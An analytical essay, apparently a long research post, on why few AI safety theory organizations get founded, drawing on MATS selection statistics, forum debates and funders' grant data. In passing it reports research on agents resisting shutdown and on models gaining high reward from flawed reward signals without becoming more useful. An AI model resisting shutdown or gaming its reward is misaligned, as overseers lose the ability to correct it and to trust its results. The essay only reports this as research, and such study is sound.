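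Some commenters supported him from experience. A leader of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, admitted to being more motivated to do new intellectual work than was best for Redwood, and suspected that the way the community rewards people with status led to worse decisions. Another commenter knew several competent builders who had drifted away from the field, partly because researchers got more respect. These are only a few people's impressions, but those people have seen the incentives firsthand.

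Kidd's growth statistics are weaker evidence. He reports that applications to MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year from mentors and 1.8-fold from fellows, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. In the original text of *AI safety undervalues founders*, he gave the mentor figure as 1.5-fold. Kidd considers how the field might grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, which would require yearly growth of 1.33-fold to 1.78-fold. At 1.25-fold a year, it would grow about sixfold. He concludes that training programmes and founders are the main constraints. But applications measure interest, and a gap between interest and jobs could equally come from a lack of money or of applicants worth hiring.

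Kidd acknowledges these limits, calling the post "a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like" and naming ChatGPT as a co-author. He also declares a conflict of interest, because he is a founder and field-builder and wants to raise the status of that group.

One of Kidd's estimates is evidence against a strong negative correlation. He wrote in the comments that about 10% of MATS alumni had founded something, which would be roughly 50 people if that rate held for all the researchers the programme has trained. He had done little to encourage them beyond giving a short talk in each programme and inviting interested fellows to chat. MATS fellows are an unusual group, and "something" may include small or short-lived projects. Still, if one fellow in ten founds something, willingness is unlikely to be the rarest of the three traits among people who already know the alignment problem.

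### How well founders must understand the problem

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, wrote a long critical reply. He also wants many more people to found organizations, but he thought Kidd's arguments were weak. He wrote that if the goal were only to employ more people in AI safety, they could join large organizations such as Anthropic or DeepMind, which can absorb many people. He thinks this would often cause harm, so he considers growth the wrong measure of success.

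Habryka's main objection is that a safety nonprofit has no market to correct it, whereas a company that misjudges its market loses customers and has to change course or close. The nonprofit's founders therefore need their own picture of the problem and their own way of telling whether they are making progress. In his experience, the founders of the best organizations wrote a lot and developed a good model of the problem while running them, though he conceded that even this is a poor predictor. He would like future founders to demonstrate their judgement in public writing, or at least to spend a long time under a mentor who has done so.

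Habryka expected that encouraging people who lack this judgement would backfire. He thought young people urged to start something in AI safety would typically end up selling AI companies practice environments for training models, which is only vaguely connected to safety. He guessed that this makes things worse, but was not confident.

Kidd answered that he knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within one or two years. Kidd also denied that founders must develop their ideas by publishing research or writing on forums. But he accepted that people who start research organizations should often lead research papers, and he later agreed that strong researchers should found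 research startups. Their positions on theory groups are therefore fairly close, and they disagree mostly about other kinds of organization, such as those for training, advocacy or products.

A commenter called Neel, who mentors at MATS, struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. He argued that founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing, with no mentor to defer to and often no clear sign when they are wrong. Someone asked whether Apollo Research had met this standard at the start. The only person anyone named was its chief operating officer, Chris Akin, who joined shortly after it began and apparently had no background in AI safety, so Apollo may be a counterexample. But Apollo evaluates models, and a test can give a result within days. The founder of a theory group may work on definitions for years before finding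 out that they lead nowhere, so early judgement matters more.

Another commenter put his hopes in "reluctant founders", researchers who create a team because they see work that needs doing and cannot do all of it themselves. He doubted that Kidd's proposals, such as more publicity for founders, would attract them. If he is right, surveys of who wants to start an organization would undercount potential theory founders, because such people do not think of themselves as founders until they face a problem too big to solve alone.

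### Talent as the constraint on the whole field

Attendees reportedly made a broader version of the claim at the Summit on Existential Security in early 2026, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). According to the organizers' summary, they broadly agreed that talent, not funding, was the binding constraint on AI safety. The claim comes from memos that attendees wrote for the meeting, but the organizers do not report how many memos made it or whether any disagreed. The summary also presents a February 2026 survey, with answers from the 59 respondents who agreed to share them, but no question compared talent with funding. The organizers used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write most of the summary and then checked its claims by hand.

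The claim about talent also covered the whole field, and the attendees' priorities lay mostly outside technical research. When respondents chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top. The claim would be as consistent with a shortage of experienced lobbyists as with a shortage of mathematicians. One respondent wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organizations, and rated this well above recruiting juniors, but did not mention theory.

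Commenters objected to how the organizers had chosen attendees. One thought the invitations favoured people with similar beliefs, and that the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also complained that the organizers had put widely read memos by prominent people on the reading list before asking attendees for their views. An organizer agreed that the event's focus shaped who came, but said that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most visible and that many people had probably formed their views earlier.

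Another critic listed five schools of thought outside the event's main circle, including the one around MIRI, an agent foundations nonprofit. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Some of the people who know most about what theoretical work requires may therefore not have been part of the agreement on talent.

"Talent" can also refer to several different jobs. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* describes 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, from which the interviewers concluded that organizations lack senior researchers who can supervise juniors. Many researchers who can do this would also be plausible founders, so a new organization may take a supervisor away from an existing one. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the funder Coefficient Giving,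 instead emphasizes the shortage of people who decide where money goes. Coefficient Giving extended its application deadline to 24 May because too few people applied. With too few grantmakers, money could go unspent while good founding teams wait for an answer.

### What theory leaders say they lack

Leaders of theory groups have described different shortages. Resolution wants experienced researchers for founding teams. Murfet wanted advice on building an institution, and Leake needed money and managers. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which works on her agenda. The request raised nothing on the funding website Manifund, although CORAL may have found money elsewhere. CORAL already had researchers and an agenda and needed money to grow, so its case doesn't concern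 founding, but it does show that not every theory leader reports a shortage of people.

Mathematicians may be easier to find than before. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum post, reports that academic mathematicians are alarmed by AI systems that prove significant theorems, and that many are reconsidering their careers. Some of those leaving for OpenAI are, in the author's judgement, as able as Christiano, and have not considered existential risk for even five minutes. The author has persuaded about 20 people to put the chance of catastrophe above 5%, mostly through conversations with colleagues and students who already trusted the author. This is one person's account, but the people it describes have mathematical depth and a reason to change jobs, and no alignment context.

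Commenters on the post disagreed about how easily such people could acquire that context. TsviBT, who had been away from alignment research for a couple of years, doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. He thought newcomers rarely stay with unresolved questions for years or keep treating basic concepts as provisional. Another commenter argued that many of the problems are either too hard or too poorly defined. For example, agent foundations researchers are looking for a theory of counterlogicals, which are statements about what would follow if a logical truth were false. Before proving anything, they have to decide what properties such a theory should have, which takes philosophical progress as well as mathematics.

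Others recommended ARC, Resolution or Kosoy's agenda as places to start. The disagreement is partly about what counts as context. A few conversations may convince a mathematician that AI is dangerous, but a founder needs deeper knowledge to choose problems that other people will spend years on. In the invented example, giving that knowledge to another 100 of the 1,000 mathematicians would raise the number of solo founders from five to ten, if those 100 were as willing to found an organization as everyone else.

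### Why theory would have fewer founders than evaluation

Low status, cautious temperaments and a shortage of senior people affect every kind of AI safety organization, so they don't explain why theory groups are rarer than other kinds. If these factors halved the number of founders everywhere, a field with 40 empirical groups and four theory groups would end up with 20 and two, and the ratio would still be ten to one. By Kidd's rough count, AI safety had about 150 organizations in late 2025, while five theory groups with known founders had started since 2021. The comparison is loose because his count includes training and policy bodies and some much older groups.

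The mathematical depth that theory requires could explain the scarcity. Suppose that 25% of the invented population can lead experiments on AI models and 5% can lead a theory programme. If the other traits are unchanged and independent, 25 people could found an empirical group alone and five could found a theory group alone. Co-founders would raise both numbers, but if each team's research lead must also have alignment context, there could be at most 500 empirical teams and 100 theory teams, still a ratio of five to one. If a third co-founder could supply the context, the limit would be 1,000 for both kinds of team, because organizers would run out before empirical researchers did, and theory would have no disadvantage.

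The combination argument therefore applies specifically to theory only if someone on the team must have both the mathematics and the alignment context. Kidd and Habryka both think strong researchers should lead research organizations, which gives some support to that requirement, as does Neel's rule about experienced co-founders. Simplex is a partial exception, since Riechers knew the mathematics for years before other people persuaded him that it mattered for AI safety.

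## Did training programmes steer people away from theory?

Mathematicians new to alignment can learn about it in training programmes, so the kind of research those programmes favour could affect how many theory founders appear a few years later. MATS is the natural programme to examine, because three of the nine theory founders took part in it and it has published a good deal about how it selects people. Its name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, but by 2026 it stood for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

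In 2023 MATS described itself as mainly a programme for prosaic alignment, which means making AI systems safe if developers build them with roughly today's methods. Its staff thought that projects that often "touch reality" tended to do the most to reduce risk. They also supported more speculative agendas, partly as a hedge and partly because one of them might change how the field thinks. The emphasis on experiments was therefore deliberate, but it is much less clear whether it left the field with fewer theorists than it would otherwise have had.

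### How MATS chooses mentors and fellows

At MATS, staff pick advisers, the advisers rate researchers who want to be mentors, the accepted mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their own projects. Staff oversee each step, but the system is meant to produce sensible decisions even in fields where staff are not experts.

For the winter 2024–25 MATS programme, 87 researchers applied to be mentors. Together they wanted about 223 fellows, but MATS planned to take 80. Twelve advisers scored the applicants from 1 to 10. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted mentors who averaged 7 or more, then added some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It took 77 fellows in the end, because some mentors chose fewer than MATS had offered them and staff could not fill all the gaps.

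| Track | Would-be mentors | Accepted mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) |
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) |
| Governance and strategy | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) |

The agency track is the closest to theory in the table. MATS used "agency" to mean modelling ideal agents, including how they interact and how one can be aligned with another. In practice the track contained agent foundations, cooperative AI (how AI systems can work together and avoid conflict), value learning (how an AI could infer what people want) and shard theory (an informal account of how values form during training). Some of this work involves little mathematics, and some mathematical work belongs to other tracks, such as Simplex, which MATS labels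 as interpretability. The share of fellows doing theory could therefore have been higher or lower than 13%.

MATS accepted six of the would-be agency mentors, or 40%, compared with 44% of all those in the table, a gap of at most one mentor. Interpretability researchers had the lowest rate, at 29%. There is little sign in this round that mentor selection worked against theory in particular. Agency mentors received fewer fellows each than most technical mentors, but MATS also considered how many fellows each mentor wanted, and theorists may have asked for fewer.

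The advisers' specialties are a better reason for concern. Six of the twelve worked on control or red-teaming and six on interpretability, while only one worked on agent foundations. At least three advisers reviewed each applicant, except for one who applied late. An agent foundations researcher who applied on time therefore needed good scores from at least two advisers who did not work in that area. MATS tried to correct for this by paying special attention to specialists' ratings when choosing mentors in neglected fields. It also accepted some people with middling scores, partly to offset its advisers' biases.

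A commenter objected that such statistics were too general for outsiders to check the chain, and asked for the advisers' names. MATS later named ten of the twelve. For summer 2025 it added several more advisers, including Gietelink Oldenziel, who had co-founded Timaeus and introduced the founders of Simplex to each other. This gave a theory founder a say in which mentors MATS accepted, although the advisers' individual ratings remained private.

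### The share of theory from 2022 to 2026

MATS has never published a consistent count of its theory mentors. The closest substitutes are the retrospectives its staff wrote after each programme, such as *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) and *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues), and the later pages on mentor selection and admissions. These sources use different categories, and some give counts of projects while others give counts of fellows.

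| Programme | Size | Evidence on theory |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Every would-be mentor accepted | No breakdown by subject |
| Summer 2023 | 60 fellows, 15 mentors | Mentors included John Wentworth and Vivek Hebbar; a third of projects were evaluations or demonstrations |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 fellows, 20 to 23 mentors | Mentors included Kosoy, Murfet and Hoogland; 79% of fellows' research was in interpretability, evaluations or oversight and control |
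| Summer 2024 | About 90 fellows, 40 mentors | MATS planned the same 79% for those three fields |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 fellows, 38 mentors | 13% of fellows in the agency track |
| Summer 2026 | 120 fellows, 100 mentors | 29% of offers went to people who had ticked Theory, often alongside other tracks |
| Autumn 2026 | Unclear | A theory track with eight streams |

The percentages cannot be compared to find a trend, because they measure different things. The 29% for summer 2026 is based on the interests people declared when they applied, and the 13% for winter 2024–25 on the fields of the mentors they worked with. The lists of mentors are a little more informative. Theory lost some mentors and gained others between summer 2023 and the following winter. Wentworth and Hebbar, both associated with agent foundations, mentored in the summer but not in the winter, when Kosoy, Murfet and Hoogland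 did.

Kidd described the winter 2023–24 cohort as the most dominated by empirical research up to then. In that programme, 44% of fellows' research was on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations, and 17% on oversight and control. MATS planned 35%, 17% and 27% for the next programme. The plan moved people from interpretability into oversight and control, and left the remaining areas, including theory, at a combined 21%. When MATS summarized the summer 2024 programme, it mentioned interpretability, evaluations, oversight and governance, but not theory.

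Even so, fellows in the most empirical cohort proved theorems. In papers that MATS lists from that cohort, Ali Cataltepe and Kosoy studied how quickly certain algorithms built from simple components can run, and Evan Ryan Gunter, Yevgeny Liokumovich and Victoria Krakovna worked out when an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one setting also won't resist it in a slightly different one. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied a standard training safeguard that penalises a model for straying too far from the original. They proved that if the reward signal contains enough extreme errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty without becoming any more useful.

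Other researchers have cited these three papers three, two and nine times. An experimental paper from the same cohort, on language models that prefer their own writing, has 449 citations, and one on a new interpretability method has 131. Experiments have a larger audience, so citations are a poor guide to quality, but they matter to someone looking for a job. At the end of that programme, more than 60% of fellows still named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. A fellow who could do either kind of work had a practical reason to choose experiments, whatever their mentor preferred.

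MATS staff worried that supporting too many mentors of one style might unintentionally shift the field, which they estimated had about 500 technical researchers when MATS was taking about 60 fellows at a time. The size of the programme depended on funding, which depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors. Funders may therefore have been responsible for some of the apparent steering by MATS.

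For the supply of founders, the number of theorists matters more than their share of fellows, and the number can grow while the share falls. If 10% of 60 fellows did theory in one year and 7.5% of 120 did in a later year, the number of theorists would rise from six to nine.

### The dispute of November 2025

Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that the field discourages founders, and the discussion under it turned to whether MATS was training the right people. Kidd had written that the standard at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. This astonished Habryka, who thought it obvious that the typical participant had become worse over the last few cohorts. He claimed that by the end of a programme about half of participants could not explain why AI might be an existential risk.

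Kidd thought this was wrong. He pointed out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, and that fellows' measured technical ability had risen. He suggested that Habryka was really noticing "an increasing pivot from more theoretical to empirical AI safety mentors and research agendas". He was willing to bet that, compared with three years earlier, the average fellow now spent much more time on experiments relative to reading about AI safety strategy, and he considered this good. MATS had tried to run strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows had engaged with them.

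This is the clearest evidence that the turn happened, since Kidd helps run the programme and was defending the change. But he gave no figures, and he was speaking about mentors and agendas in general, not just mathematical ones. He thought that the share of fellows who were good at linking theory to experiment had fallen, but that their number had generally risen as the programme grew.

Habryka replied that a falling acceptance rate is not evidence of quality, because it would also fall if more people tried to game admissions. He suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted little beyond machine-learning skill. Kidd largely accepted this description but still saw the shift as an improvement. He added that the change might reverse once AI systems could do more of the experimental work.

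Neither side had good data on quality. In an analysis of admissions attributed to MATS (2026), mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026. This matches neither the decline Habryka described nor the steady rise Kidd described. But the mentors changed from one programme to the next, and a mentor who wants a good programmer may give full marks to someone who has barely thought about existential risk. One commenter, who had been a fellow in both 2023 and 2025, thought some fellows in the later programme had never seriously considered the risk but most were very concerned about it.

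Another critic, Jeremy, went further, writing that MATS had pushed out nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment and replaced them with people working on easier and useless ones. Kidd said the complaint concerned two mentors in particular. He said the decision had been hard and that he had relied on experts in their field and feedback from past fellows. He added that one of the two had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. Jeremy confirmed that he had meant these two and said he did not know the details. He praised MATS as exceptionally well run, but maintained that its leaders should not let a committee judge which research matters.

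Two mentors are far fewer than the original accusation implied. But MATS had only six agency mentors in winter 2024–25, and losing two from a group that size would mean losing a third. Jeremy's argument also depends on his view of which problems are real, and many people in the field reject that view.

The parts of the exchange about alignment context matter most for founders. A fellow who has learned only to carry out a mentor's experiment has had little practice choosing problems for other people. One MATS mentor wrote that most projects at a recent poster session looked shallow to him, though he acknowledged that deep work is hard to do in three months. He argued that even if mentors want their fellows to think carefully, the fellows' careers benefit more from results that others can easily recognize. He had picked people for his own stream who would be happy to sit and think for the whole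 programme.

### The summer 2026 admissions data

For summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, and figures from that round allow a rough test of whether the programme was short of theory candidates or of places for them. The figures come from an analysis dated 10 May 2026. It names no author or publisher and is on a general hosting service, not the MATS website, so it isn't certain who published it. Its content almost certainly came from inside MATS, because it draws on application data, mentors' evaluations of fellows and a survey of alumni, and it recommends changes to the next round of admissions. Its counts of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors also match those MATS announced on its website.

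An AI tool may have written some of it, since one note mentions saving a problem to "project memory". The analysis also contains mistakes. One page puts the number of people who reached the final stage at 804, another at 1,059. The figures below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | Ticked Theory | Ticked Empirical | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 | 2,203 |
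| Passed the first screen | 600 | 1,592 | 1,991 |
| Reached the final stage | 229 | 638 | 804 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 75 | 147 | 189 |
| Received an offer | 36 | 107 | 126 |
| Offers as a share of those ranked | 48% | 73% | 67% |

A stream ranks the applicants it would like to take. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains that cohort size limits the number of offers but not the number of applicants ranked. If a stream with two places finds two suitable people, both get offers, so the share of ranked applicants who get offers is 100%. If it finds five, three go on the waiting list and the rate is 40%. A low rate therefore suggests that there were more suitable candidates than places.

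Of the 75 people who ticked Theory and were ranked by at least one stream, 39 received no offer. Among people who reached the final stage, 33% of those who ticked Theory were ranked, compared with 23% of those who ticked Empirical. The Theory group did worse at each of the other stages. According to the analysis's commentary, theory applicants passed at higher rates at most stages, but its table shows this at only one of the four.

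This hints that MATS ran short of places before it ran short of theory candidates. The main problem with that reading is that applicants could tick as many tracks as they liked. MATS made 126 offers, 107 of them to people who had ticked Empirical and 19 to people who had not. So at least 17 of the 36 people with offers who had ticked Theory had also ticked Empirical, and any of them might have received an offer from a stream that ran experiments. For the same reason, the streams that ranked the other 39 may not have been theory streams.

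Comparing groups that do not overlap removes part of the problem. Of the 189 people ranked, 114 had not ticked Theory, and 90 of those (79%) received offers, compared with 48% of those who had ticked it. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have other causes. Streams differ in how many people they rank for each place, and theory mentors may write longer lists. Someone with broad interests may also tick Theory without being any mentor's first choice.

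A shortage of training places could come from a shortage of mentors. In 2023 MATS staff called mentors' time their limiting constraint. A theory mentor must be able to direct other people's research in the subject, and someone who can do that might also be able to found an organization. If there were too few such people to teach the available candidates, the scarcity of senior theorists would explain the low offer rate, and more paid places would not have helped much. But if MATS had turned away good theory mentors for lack of money or office space, expanding the programme would have trained more theorists.

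A mentor's ranking also doesn't show that a candidate could lead an organization. In winter 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues asked mentors what their fellows were capable of. The mentors thought that 16% of the 56 fellows they assessed, or about nine people, could found an AI safety research organization. If the 39 unsuccessful applicants resembled those fellows, about six of them might have been able to found one, though probably fewer could have founded a theory organization.

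### How the scoring treated mathematicians

In summer 2026, an AI system scored each MATS application before any mentor saw it. The formula for the empirical track gave 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills such as communication. Mathematics made up a fifth of technical execution, or 7% of the total score, compared with 17.5% for machine-learning engineering and 10.5% for software engineering.

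A separate rule could have lowered mathematicians' scores much more. MATS multiplied each applicant's research-skills score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant to the streams they applied for, by 0.85 if it was from an adjacent field and by 0.6 if it was distant. A hypothetical mathematician who scored 9 out of 10 for research, 10 for mathematics, 3 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software engineering and 7 for soft skills would total about 7.2 with directly relevant experience, but 5.4 with distant experience. An ordinary machine-learning researcher with directly relevant experience and scores of 7, 5, 8, 7 and 7 in the same categories would total 7.0, overtaking the mathematician if the mathematician's experience was rated distant.

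These weights did not apply to the theory track, and it is unclear how MATS scored people who ticked only Theory. The formula therefore cannot explain why theory applicants were less likely to receive offers. But it could have made it harder for mathematicians to enter the programme through an empirical stream. Riechers might have taken that route if he had applied in 2026. His field was physics, but he knew little about machine learning when he joined.

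Mentors did not always weight skills the way the formula did. Interpretability mentors gave mathematics considerable weight when they ranked applicants. The machine-learning engineering score had the largest weight of the technical skills in the formula, but it did not help predict rankings once the other scores were known. MATS had also used a general programming test for years, and found that good results helped applicants get in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. A mathematician who programmed slowly might therefore have been rejected from an empirical stream for a weakness that made little difference there.

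### The theory track of autumn 2026

MATS is running a theory track with eight streams from 28 September to 4 December 2026. Five of them are clearly mathematical. Abram Demski's stream studies when one learner with limited reasoning power can justifiably trust another. ARC is looking for people with a strong mathematical background to work on explaining what happens inside neural networks. Simplex is continuing its research on the geometry of networks' internal states. A fourth stream uses statistical physics to build simplified models of training failures, such as AI systems exploiting flaws in their reward. The fifth uses complexity theory to study how AI systems could prove that their outputs are correct.

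Two of the remaining streams are mostly philosophical. One concerns the welfare and moral status of AI systems. The other aims to make AI models better at conceptual questions that have no easily checked answer. The eighth stream, on intelligence as the product of many interacting agents, could become mathematical, but its mentor requires no specific qualifications and asks mainly for clear and curious thinking.

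Demski rates a candidate's fit for his stream as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill, so someone who scored 6 out of 10 in both would rate higher (36) than someone who scored 9 in one and 3 in the other (27). These skills are close to the combination of mathematics and alignment context that a theory founder needs, and the stream may prepare founders better than one that selects on mathematics alone.

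The theory organizations ARC and Simplex run two of the five mathematical streams. New theory organizations can therefore create places for future theorists, and a shortage of them limits how many the field can train. The number of places in each stream is unclear, so counting streams may overstate how much mathematics the programme teaches. The track also came too late to affect the number of organizations founded between 2023 and 2025. MATS expects theoretical work to take longer than experiments, and many fellows to still be refining their results after the ten weeks end.

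### Whether theorists switched or never applied

An emphasis on experiments could have reduced the supply of theory founders in two ways. Fellows who wanted to do theory may have moved to empirical work, or people interested in theory may have looked at the list of mentors and not applied. There is little direct evidence for either explanation, and each would call for a different remedy.

The best-documented departures from theory happened after people had left the programme. In the discussion of the winter 2023–24 retrospective, Kidd named five researchers with MATS connections, including Hebbar, Kwa and Peter Barnett, whose work on what he called empirical agent foundations had not continued at MIRI. He would have been excited to see it continue. Barnett moved into technical governance at MIRI. Hebbar co-wrote an experimental paper on making language models more robust, while Kwa was an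 author of the mathematical paper on reward errors. These few careers suggest that a shortage of lasting theory jobs can lead people to leave theory even if their training gave them a chance to work on it.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 78% of the 72 who replied were working on alignment, either in an organization or independently. The headline figures do not separate theory from experiments, so the 78% would include any theorist who had switched to experimental work. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those with good careers may have been more willing to do so.

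MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 37% of the 108 people who accepted offers for summer 2026 joined the stream they had ranked first, and 61%, including those, joined one of their top three. Another 22% joined a stream lower on their list. That 22% could include theorists who settled for experiments, but also experimenters who settled for a different kind of experiment. The remaining 17% joined a stream that was not on their list, often because they had never submitted one.

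To find out, MATS would need to add each stream's subject to these records, information it appears to have already. If 20 fellows had ranked a theory stream first but 12 of them had joined an empirical one, and only two fellows had moved the other way, that would be strong evidence of diversion. A follow-up two years later could show whether the eight who stayed in theory were more likely to found a theory organization than the 12 who left.

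People who never applied are harder to study. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that the pool grew from 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 to 2,210 for summer 2026. The recorded share with doctoral-level education fell from 28% to 8% between the last two programmes, but the shares for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, so the drop is more likely to come from a change in the form or in how MATS processed the answers than from a real decline. The figures also do not distinguish doctorates in mathematics from those in other subjects.

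One prospective applicant wrote in the November 2025 discussion that mentors willing to let newcomers simply think about intelligence had been very hard to find, which made them unsure whether to apply. This person had no doctorate or technical background, so a mathematician's experience may differ. A survey of mathematicians who had heard of MATS but not applied could ask whether they had found a suitable mentor on the list and what they did instead. By summer 2026, at least, 31% of applicants were ticking Theory. Because they gave up nothing by ticking it, the figure doesn't show how many would have chosen theory over a place in an empirical stream.

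## Was money available to people who wanted to start theory organizations?

A mathematician who knows enough about alignment to lead a research programme still needs funding for it. It is hard to tell from funders' totals whether that funding was available between 2023 and 2026, because funders rarely report theory separately from other technical research, and a funder with plenty of money may still reject most founders.

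### Hobbhahn's post and Open Philanthropy's reply

Marius Hobbhahn had recently started Apollo Research when he published *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). Its first hiring round was still open, but he already thought he could start a handful of new organizations from its applicants alone. He guessed, without a solid method, that AI safety had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low figure counted people who could contribute within a month of starting work, and the high figure included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring.

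He was less sure about money. Funders had been giving AI safety high double-digit millions of dollars a year, so he expected them to back new groups that met their standards, though he didn't know how high those standards were. He suggested a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for groups of up to five, enough for about a year of research. A group of five would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million. He argued that failures would waste little because many of the people involved would otherwise have had no job in AI safety.

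Hobbhahn named two fairly junior researchers whose work he would back with at least $500,000 for a year. One was Jesse Hoogland, whose research became Timaeus's agenda. The other was Kaarel, who worked on finding out what a model knows from its internal states.

Hobbhahn thought people who could both build an organization and steer its research might be rare, and he listed this among several possible reasons for the shortage of organizations. He also thought past disappointments had made funders cautious. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, had given OpenAI a large early grant, and OpenAI then became a leading developer of the technology that safety researchers worry about. He suspected that funders were waiting for good proposals while potential founders were waiting for signs that money was available.

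Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical safety grants, replied under Hobbhahn's post that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety and would be excited to fund some new organizations. But she wrote that someone who read the post and tried to start one would not "necessarily have an easy time raising funding from us". She had no team yet, and had spent her first months in the job on applicants who had lost money in the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. She had deliberately not held an open call because she could not have kept up with the applications.

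Cotra's other reason, which would have applied even with more staff, was that grants to start organizations often led to complications that academic grants did not, especially when the founders were young and inexperienced. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's doctorate or career change. Cotra was very uncertain about this policy, and senior staff had not had time to work out a clear position.

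### How a funder can have money and a high bar at once

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant officer has 1,000 hours a year to assess new proposals. She needs 20 hours for an academic project and 100 hours for a new organization, because she has to judge its management and governance as well as its research. She could therefore assess five academic projects in the time she spends on one new organization. Even with unlimited grant money, she should choose the organization only if she expects it to do more good than all five projects. Hiring a second grant officer would lower that bar by adding hours for assessment.

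Assessment capacity can be added to the model of the binding constraint. If E is the number of new organizations that funders have time to assess and approve in a year, then

N = min(T, B/C, A, E).

If there are six founding teams, five open agendas and money for ten organizations, but grantmakers have time to approve only two, then only two organizations start. Four teams go without money, and funders keep 80% of their budget. The founders could reasonably complain about a lack of funding, but the shortage would be of grantmakers.

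The number of fundable teams also depends on how much risk funders will accept. Suppose a funder estimates that ten teams have chances of success ranging from 5% to 50%, in steps of five percentage points. If the funder requires at least a 40% chance, three teams are fundable. If the funder accepts 20%, seven are. The founders are equally able in both cases, so a shortage of founders can't be cleanly separated from a shortage of money.

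Open Philanthropy's standard for funding mattered beyond its own grants. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in the same discussion that other institutional funders lacked either the technical knowledge or the nerve to back projects Open Philanthropy had not funded. The manager's impression was that they saved their money, followed Open Philanthropy or chose obviously safe projects. If five funders each have a 20% chance of approving a team and decide independently, the team has a 67% chance of at least one grant, but that chance falls to 20% if four of them copy the fifth.

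### Philanthropic funders

The Long-Term Future Fund was short of money in 2023. Even if donations to the fund doubled, its manager expected it to support additional independent researchers and existing grantees before most new organizations. Tamsin Leake's experience fits these priorities, since she had a grant from the fund for her own research but was still looking for money for Orthogonal. Another researcher complained of waiting about ten weeks for a decision and then being rejected without any questions or feedback.

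The manager knew less about the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another major donor to AI safety, but thought it had trouble hiring good grantmakers. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, and Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million. It is unclear how much of either sum was meant for theory.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes Open Philanthropy as the largest philanthropic funder in the area and puts its 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million. Transformer receives most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki, an online database, cites a LessWrong analysis that counted $28 million in technical safety grants that year, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks. That is about $19 million for evaluations and benchmarks and about $9 million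 for everything else, including theory. The two totals probably differ because they use different categories. Someone who could have founded either an evaluation group or a theory group in 2024 had a clear financial reason to choose evaluation.

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy held the kind of open call that Cotra had put off. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if enough good proposals arrived. Grants ranged from credits for using AI models to seed funding for new research organizations. To start, applicants needed to submit only a 300-word expression of interest by 15 April. The call listed 21 research areas in five categories. According to Granted AI, a grants directory, one category was theoretical work on aligning superintelligent systems, and projects could last from 6 to 24 months.

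None of the five theory groups with known founders started in 2025. If a lack of seed money had been the only obstacle, the call should have led to at least one. But a group that won a grant late in the year may not have announced itself until 2026, and theorists competed with applicants from many other research areas. It is unclear how many theory groups applied.

Some funding for theory went to universities instead of new theory organizations. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* records a three-year, $1.65 million grant made in May 2025 for Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and computational complexity. That is $550,000 a year, slightly more than Hobbhahn's minimum for a group of five. Aaronson was already a professor, and his university could employ his staff and handle the accounts, so the grant avoided many of the complications Cotra associated with new organizations.

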